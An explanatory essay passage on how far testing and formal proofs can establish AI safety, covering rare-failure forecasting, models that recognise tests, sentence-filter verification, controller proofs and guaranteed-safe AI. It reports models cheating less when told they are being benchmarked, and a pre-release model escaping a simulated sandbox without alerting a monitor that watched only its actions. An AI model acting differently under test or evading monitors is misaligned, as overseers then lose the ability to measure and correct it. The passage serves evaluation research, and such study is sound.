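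Given this record, a failed attack is meaningful evidence of robustness only if the attackers were skilled, knew how the defence worked and had time to adapt to it. A sound proof holds throughout the region it covers, however skilled the attacker.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Even a one-in-a-million failure matters for a language model, because popular models answer billions of queries a day. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate failure rates too small to measure by ordinary sampling.

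*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two kinds of method for estimating how often a small transformer would rank one particular, very unlikely token first when its inputs follow a known distribution.

Importance sampling samples more heavily where failures are common, then corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling. On the two-neuron network, every failure of the rule "$y$ is at most 1.99" has $x_1$ above 0.9, a strip covering one-twentieth of the square. About 5% of random points in the strip break the rule, so the rate for the whole square is 5% divided by 20, or 0.25%. A few hundred samples from the strip give a fair estimate. If there were other failures near $x_1 = -1$, sampling only the strip would miss them and the estimate would be too low.

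The second kind of method extrapolates from the model's internal values. One version runs the model on ordinary inputs, records the gap between the rare token's score and the highest score, fits a normal curve to these gaps, and calculates how often the gap should reach zero. It can do this without finding an input that triggers the rare output, but the result depends on the curve being accurate far beyond the recorded gaps.

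On two small transformers, importance sampling was typically off by a factor of about 4 to 6, and extrapolation by about 7 to 12. (These factors are converted from squared errors on a logarithmic scale.) Guessing the same probability every time was off by a factor of about 13, so extrapolation was only a modest improvement.

Importance sampling can also dangerously underestimate rare events. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), it often finds no triggering input for the rarest outputs, and its estimate then drops to zero. Extrapolation more often overestimates rare events, which wastes effort but is safer.

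Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with full-sized models. A prompt that has produced only refusals may still have a small probability of producing a harmful answer, and this probability carries more information than a pass or a fail. They measured it for each test prompt and looked at how the highest values grow as the number of prompts increases. If $Q(n)$ is the level that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, their method assumes that for large $n$

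$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

and finds the constants $C$ and $k$ from the ten highest values in the test set. Suppose the measured levels were $10^{-8}$ for one prompt in 10 and $10^{-4}$ for one in 100. The exponent halves with every tenfold increase, so the forecast continues like this:

| One prompt in | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00000001 |
| 100 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 |
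| 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.32 |

Testing 100 prompts would probably produce no harmful answer, but the worst prompt out of 100,000 is forecast to produce one about a third of the time.

To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 prompts asking how to make dangerous substances and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst of the rest. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. The overall average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the data instead of the extreme values.

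Other quantities were easier to forecast. The average error was a factor of six or seven for the share of prompts likely to elicit a key word of the harmful answer, even though no test prompt had crossed the threshold. With that accuracy, a developer can tell whether a problem will probably appear in the first week or not for years. The method still assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they differ.

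### When a model recognises the test

A capable model that can tell tests from real use may behave differently in the two. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

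Tests and real inputs may not come from the same distribution. Suppose a model fails at rate $p_T$ on inputs that look like tests and at rate $p_U$ on inputs that don't. If all the tests look like tests, passing them limits only $p_T$, and $p_U$ could be anything, however many such tests are run.

If the 96% figure applied to three million clean tests, only 120,000 of them would show how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test. The limit on $p_U$ would then be one in 40,000 instead of one in a million. Even this is optimistic, because the model might suspect a test without writing that down, and the unsuspected tests may not resemble ordinary use.

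A model that suspects it is being tested may not act on that suspicion, and the evidence about behaviour is mixed. The November 2026 post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment where it could cheat. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate hardly changed (57% and 53%). The experiment covered one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

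*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) also describes evidence from Anthropic's own audits. Readings of Mythos 5.2's internal state linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

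*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. Tests can therefore make a model look less safe than it is, so a developer cannot correct for the bias by assuming that models always behave better when tested.

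### When a limit on frequency is enough

Many decisions require only a limit on how often a system fails. A hospital comparing two systems for reading X-rays can estimate how many scans each will misread by testing both on a few thousand representative scans. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that can be claimed with scientific justification "relatively modest", but modest levels are often useful. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that reliability figures help show that a system's risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Ashmore gives one case in which engineers can obtain these figures, and accepts that this will not be practical for every system.

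Worst-case proofs are also limited, because they apply only within their input region. The aircraft proof about an intruder straight ahead covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, but not 1,801. Local robustness proofs cover far smaller regions. A new photograph will almost never be within one brightness step of a test photograph at every pixel, so proofs about 10,000 test images cover practically no new photographs. Certified accuracy gives a statistical estimate for new images if, as testing also assumes, they come from the same source as the test images. If 66% of test images have proofs, about 66% of new images should be provable too.

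A limit on how often a system fails is less useful when the system is heavily used and a single failure can do great harm. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million allows a thousand failures daily. That may be tolerable if the failures are clumsy translations, but not if they are instructions for making a nerve agent. The limit is even less useful against attackers, because they do not pick inputs at random.

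### What would make test results transferable

The most direct evidence would come from inputs recorded in real use. If testers replay them exactly, nothing in them distinguishes the test from real use. This works for an image classifier or a single reply from a chatbot. With an agent, the recording stops being useful as soon as the agent's action differs from the recorded one, because testers then have to simulate how the world responds.

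A second kind of evidence is evaluation invariance, cheema's term for a model behaving the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Testers could run the same tasks with and without signs of a test, including false descriptions of what the test measures, and check that the failure rate stays the same. One sentence was enough to expose a large difference in Fable 5.2. If a model passed many such comparisons, testers would have some reason to trust the limit from the rule of three.

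Developers could also publish failure forecasts before a release and compare them with the failures seen afterwards. A mismatch would show that the test results do not carry over to real use. A forecast that is right about failures that occur once in a thousand uses could still be wrong about those that occur once in a billion.

Such a comparison requires somebody to notice the failures in use, which is getting harder. In its account of the AISI findings, 凤凰网 describes an experiment in which models tried to leave a weakly protected simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. The pre-release Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of all runs, but 45% of the attempts it made succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A developer who relies on a monitor to count failures would therefore need to plant known failures, measure the share that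 the monitor catches, and adjust the count. If the monitor caught only half of the planted failures, the true number of failures would be about twice the number it caught, or higher if real failures are harder to spot than planted ones.

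## Which properties can be stated and proved, and for which part of a system

To verify a property of a network, someone must first write it as a formula over the network's inputs and outputs, and nobody has such a formula for much of what people want from AI. Testers can still count failures without one, as long as somebody recognises a failure on seeing it.

### What people know how to write down

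Cordeiro and colleagues sort the properties that researchers verify into three groups. Geometric properties, such as local robustness, depend only on distances between inputs, not on what the inputs mean. Hyper-properties, such as global robustness, must hold for every input. Domain-specific properties come from people who know the application, and usually consist of intervals on the inputs and outputs, like the rules for the aircraft networks.

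"This camera system recognises pedestrians" fits none of these groups, because pedestrians are as hard to define in terms of pixels as the dogs in Bollig's example. Researchers instead prove local robustness around each picture in a labelled collection. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that these proofs use the regions around the pictures in place of the data manifold, the set of inputs the network will actually receive, because the manifold usually has no precise mathematical definition. The regions are a poor substitute because they contain almost no new photographs.

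"Does not deceive" is even harder to specify. Whether the sentence "the meeting is at three" is deceptive depends on when the meeting is, what the model has stored about it and how the reader will interpret the sentence. The tokens contain none of this information, so the same sentence can be honest in one context and deceptive in another. A specification would have to include the relevant facts and a reliable way to read the model's beliefs from its internal values, and researchers have not agreed on such a method.

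Better specification languages help only with properties that people can already define. The new version of VNN-LIB, for example, lets one property refer to several networks, which the old version could not do, according to Ladner and colleagues. But people must still define a pedestrian themselves before they can write a property about pedestrians.

### The embedding gap in a sentence filter

Even a requirement that people can state exactly may change meaning when it is expressed in terms of a network's inputs. Networks accept only lists of numbers, so an engineer might code a yes-or-no question as 1 or 0. Verifiers usually let such an input take any value from 0 to 1, because checking the two cases separately takes longer. They may then report a counterexample at 0.97, which is neither yes nor no. This mismatch between a property of the world and a property of vectors is called the embedding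 gap.

The gap is much wider for language. Some laws require a chatbot to admit that it is a machine when a user asks, and users can phrase that question in endless ways. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) studied filters that detect this question and requests for medical advice. Their work was part of the project that produced the safeNLP benchmark. The proofs again cover only the small network that classifies the sentence vectors, and *ANTONIO* (2023) concludes that verification has to focus on that network.

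Casadio and colleagues drew a region around each example sentence and tried to prove that the filter gives the right answer everywhere inside it. They also generated new rewordings of the sentences, 144,500 for the robot question and 11,209 for the medical queries, and counted how many fell inside any region:

| Region around each sentence | Robot: regions proved | Robot: rewordings inside | Medical: regions proved | Medical: rewordings inside |
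|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny cube (±0.005) | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Larger cube (±0.05) | 1.8% | 38.5% | 38.0% | 28.5% |
| Box around sample rewordings | 11.7% | 47.7% | 61.6% | 28.7% |
| The same boxes, after training on them | 45.1% | 47.7% | 82.2% | 28.7% |

(The first row comes from a verifier that only computes bounds, the others from Marabou.)

A certificate for the medical filter could truthfully list a 97.9% pass rate for the tiny cubes, even though those cubes contain only ten of the 11,209 rewordings. Casadio and colleagues call results of this kind "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless".

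Boxes that follow the actual rewordings do better, especially after training that searches each box for the filter's worst mistakes. But the table counts rewordings in all the boxes, including those without a proof. If the proved boxes hold a typical share of the rewordings, the proofs cover about a fifth of those for the robot question and a quarter of the medical ones. Coverage may be lower for real users' rewordings, because software made the ones tested, often by swapping letters or deleting words.

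Faster verifiers will not change this, since the best tools already solve every safeNLP problem within the 20-second limit. The remaining problem is to determine which sentences the boxes contain.

Some boxes contain vectors for sentences with the wrong meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna, a language model, to reword a message in which a user says they like chatting to humans and asks "are you one?" Vicuna produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about robots. If the vector for this sentence lies in a box where the filter is proved to classify everything as a question about robots, the filter is guaranteed to misclassify it.

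Two people checked 50 of Vicuna's rewordings of sentences from the robot dataset. One judged that 78% still belonged to the original class and the other 70%, and they often disagreed about which ones did. Another rewording turned "Hair loss!" into "Thy hairline doth recede, leaving naught behind!" If a filter blocks risky questions, such errors mostly cause it to refuse harmless ones. They are more dangerous if the proved box is meant to contain only safe sentences, because a harmful sentence may then be let through and certified as safe.

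### A complete chain of proofs for a simple car

For some systems, people can connect a property of vectors to a property of the world. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues do this in *Vehicle* for a simulated car driving in a crosswind on a straight road 6 metres wide. At each step, a small network receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's position, $p_t$ and $p_{t-1}$, measured from the middle of the road, and returns a change $c$ to the car's sideways velocity. A reading can be wrong by up to 0.25, and the wind speed can shift by up to 1 per step.

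The network has to satisfy one condition. Whenever both readings are within 3.25 of the middle,

$$-1.25 \;<\; c + 2p_t - p_{t-1} \;<\; 1.25 .$$

The expression in the middle predicts the car's next position. If neither the wind nor the steering changed, the car would move as far in the next step as it did in the last one and arrive at $p_t + (p_t - p_{t-1})$. The steering adds $c$ to this. Sensor errors can put the prediction off by at most $3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$, so without a new gust the car would end up within 2 of the middle of the road. A gust adds at most 1, so the car stays within 3 and remains on the road. The next reading is then within 3.25, so the condition applies again, and the argument repeats for as long as the car drives.

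Marabou checks the condition on the network, and the proof assistant Agda checks the argument about the car. Daggitt and colleagues' tool, Vehicle, translates between them. It rescales positions from metres to the range that the network uses, where 3.25 becomes 0.90625, so that users don't have to write the condition twice and keep the two versions consistent.

Each step in this argument is proved, but the argument relies on assumptions about the wind and the sensor. If the wind shifts by 1.5, the theorem no longer applies. For a pedestrian detector, the middle step is missing because nobody can translate "a person is crossing" into inequalities over pixels.

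### Controllers with known physics

Control engineering has many usable specifications, since physics supplies equations for the machine and engineers know which states are dangerous. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a friendly competition on such problems. Four tools worked on 12 benchmarks, each with one or more networks controlling a simulated machine. A closed-loop proof, which covers the controller and the machine together, proceeds in rounds:

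1. Start with the set of all allowed starting states.
2. Bound the network's outputs over that set.
3. Use the machine's equations to bound every state it can reach before the network acts again.
4. Repeat from the new set until the time limit, checking that no set touches a forbidden state.

Each round inherits the overestimate from the one before, so a controller that acts often is harder to verify than one that acts rarely.

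In the cruise-control benchmark, a car follows another that suddenly brakes, and a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the following car's acceleration. The gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. All four tools proved this, taking between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds.

The proof covers five seconds of driving. It assumes that the cars start 79 to 100 metres apart, that each starting speed lies within a range of 0.2 metres per second, and that both cars respond exactly as the equations predict, with a fixed coefficient for air drag. It also assumes that the network receives the true distance and speeds, and the model does not include the effects of a wet road or a dirty radar.

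Small changes in such assumptions can reverse the result. Three tools proved that a network keeps a pendulum within its limits when the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, can only model a network that reacts continuously, and it found a violation in that case. The pendulum is also idealised, with no friction and a gravitational constant of 1 instead of 9.8.

Another benchmark involves a vertical collision-avoidance system related to ACAS Xu. The exact proofs about ACAS Xu concerned the network's advice, whereas this benchmark tests whether the aircraft stay apart. That also depends on how the pilot accelerates, so a proof about the network alone cannot establish it. When the aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, the tools proved it safe if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, and found a near-collision if the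 pilot always chooses the worst.

Together, the tools settled 10 of the 12 benchmarks, counting the collision problem in its simplified versions. Some of the answers were counterexamples, including one for the model aeroplane. In the robot-navigation benchmark, the tool CORA verified a controller trained for robustness in 2 seconds but took nearly 7 minutes to verify one with ordinary training.

The two unsettled benchmarks are balancing a pole on a cart and docking a spacecraft. For the pole, CORA succeeded only when every starting range was reduced to 40% of its size. The spacecraft has linear equations of motion, four state variables and a controller with two hidden layers, but its speed limit is a non-linear function of its position. Simulations suggest that the spacecraft stays within the limit, but CORA's bounds grew uncontrollably. All the networks in the competition have at most a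 thousand neurons and 12 inputs, so none takes a camera image as input.

### Proofs for advanced AI

Some researchers want guarantees of this form for far more capable systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out the programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
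- A verifier produces a proof, open to audit, that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

In the example of the car in the wind, the world model is the equations of motion and the limits on wind and sensor error, the specification is that the car stays on the road, and Marabou and Agda together are the verifier. The guarantee may also be a limit on the probability of harm.

Tegmark and Omohundro had made a stronger claim in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), whose subtitle calls such proofs "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They argue that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, and that people don't need to trust or understand whatever found a proof, because checking it is much easier than finding it. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark adds that a proof checker can be as short as 300 lines of Python.

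In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) disputes the programme. A proof concerns symbols, so it can guarantee properties of a model of the world, but not of the world itself. Dickson argues that the threats people fear most, such as engineered pathogens, involve systems too complex to model in enough detail, and that nobody could measure their starting conditions accurately enough. Advanced AI might eventually help with both problems, but Dickson expects that help to come too late.

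Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, answered such criticisms in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann mainly argues that the guarantees were always relative to a model, and that an incomplete model can be useful if it accounts for its uncertainty.

The example of the car in the wind supports this reply. Its proof uses a limit on how quickly the wind can change instead of aerodynamics, and engineers can measure gusts to choose a cautious limit. The same approach could cover many machines in controlled settings. The equivalent limit for an AI that talks to people is much less clear. Nobody knows a bound on what a persuasive message can lead its readers to do, and a bound loose enough to be certain to hold would rule out almost every message.

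A capable AI also makes errors in the world model more dangerous. Unlike a natural disturbance such as wind, an AI that searches for plans that satisfy the formal specification may find exactly the plans for which the model is wrong, as an attacker finds the rare inputs that random tests miss. A system can cause harm by making one of a theorem's assumptions false, even though Tegmark and Omohundro are right that no intelligence can break the theorem itself.

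On present evidence, Dickson's case is stronger for general-purpose AI and weaker for narrow machines, where supporters of the programme are more convincing. Closed-loop tools still cannot verify the docking of a simulated spacecraft with four state variables, a much simpler problem than modelling a cell or a society.

### Proving the software instead of the network

Tegmark's talk proposes a way to avoid proofs about large networks. Developers would use the most powerful networks to discover algorithms, have them write those algorithms as ordinary programs, and deploy only programs that come with a proof. In this approach, which Tegmark calls "vericoding", a person writes the specification, the AI writes the program and the proof, and a small checker confirms the proof. Tegmark compares this to an engineer inventing a better way to fly a rocket to a space station, where people would ask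 for the code and verify it rather than have the engineer steer.

In tests by Tegmark's group, AI systems were given only a specification and had to write a program and prove that it met the specification. They succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, a proof assistant. On the easier task of proving that an existing program meets its specification, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

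By October 2026, AI was writing such proofs for software already in use. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem. In some cases, Claude first patched bugs it had found. By comparison, experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, an operating system kernel.

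The project is strong evidence that AI can remove much of the labour from software verification. Its theorems describe the libraries, not Claude's weights, and would be just as valid if a less trustworthy model had found the proofs. They therefore guarantee nothing about Claude, including whether it will answer the next question honestly or write safe code when nobody asks for a proof.

The specifications also describe familiar properties, such as the absence of memory errors, which programmers have long agreed on how to define. The proof for one RISC-V library shows that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover longer inputs, programs with several threads, or wrong answers that cause no crash. If an AI also writes the specification, a person still has to read it, because a proof checker will accept a correct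 proof of the wrong statement.

It is unclear how much of what a network learns can be converted into code. Tegmark conjectures that the share grows with intelligence, so future systems could convert much of what they have learned. This is plausible for route planning or rocket control but more doubtful for vision, since people recognise pedestrians effortlessly but have never managed to write a program that does it as well as a trained network. Even if an AI wrote one, its developers would still lack a specification to prove it against.

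Verified software can limit what an unverified neural network does. Suppose an AI agent runs inside a sandbox, and a proof shows that the sandbox's software blocks every network connection except those on a list. The proof holds for any command the agent issues, however capable the agent is, as long as the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. The sandbox does not stop the agent from misleading the person who reads its output.

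### Demonstrations that could change minds

Supporters of the guaranteed-safety programme could test the objection that proofs concern only models by verifying a physical machine that uses a camera. A warehouse robot would be a reasonable first candidate. They would publish every assumption in the world model beforehand, then run the machine for a year with instruments to detect violations of those assumptions. If violations were no more frequent than predicted, even when a hostile team tried to cause them, the objection would matter much less in practice and sceptics would have reason to reconsider. A proof for the docking benchmark would show progress in the tools, but it would not answer Dickson, because the physics in that problem is already known.

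Supporters should lower their expectations if such trials keep failing for reasons that nobody thought to include in the model. A few surprises would be normal, as in engineering generally. But if people kept finding more missing assumptions after each revision, that would suggest that world models for open environments are out of reach.

Researchers could test Tegmark's conjecture more easily by taking networks of increasing ability, asking AI systems to turn what each has learned into readable code, and measuring what share of the original performance the code retains. The tasks should include some with a clear specification, such as docking, and some without, such as recognising pedestrians. If the share rose with ability on both kinds of task, vericoding could eventually replace many deployed networks. If it rose only on tasks with a clear specification, verified code would remain useful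 mainly in the software around the network.

The missing evidence is simpler to collect for sentence filters. Developers could record how real users ask whether they are talking to a machine, then report what share of those questions, and how many unrelated sentences, fall inside proved boxes. A filter that covered 95% of real questions and almost nothing else would show that the embedding gap is manageable for at least one legally required property.
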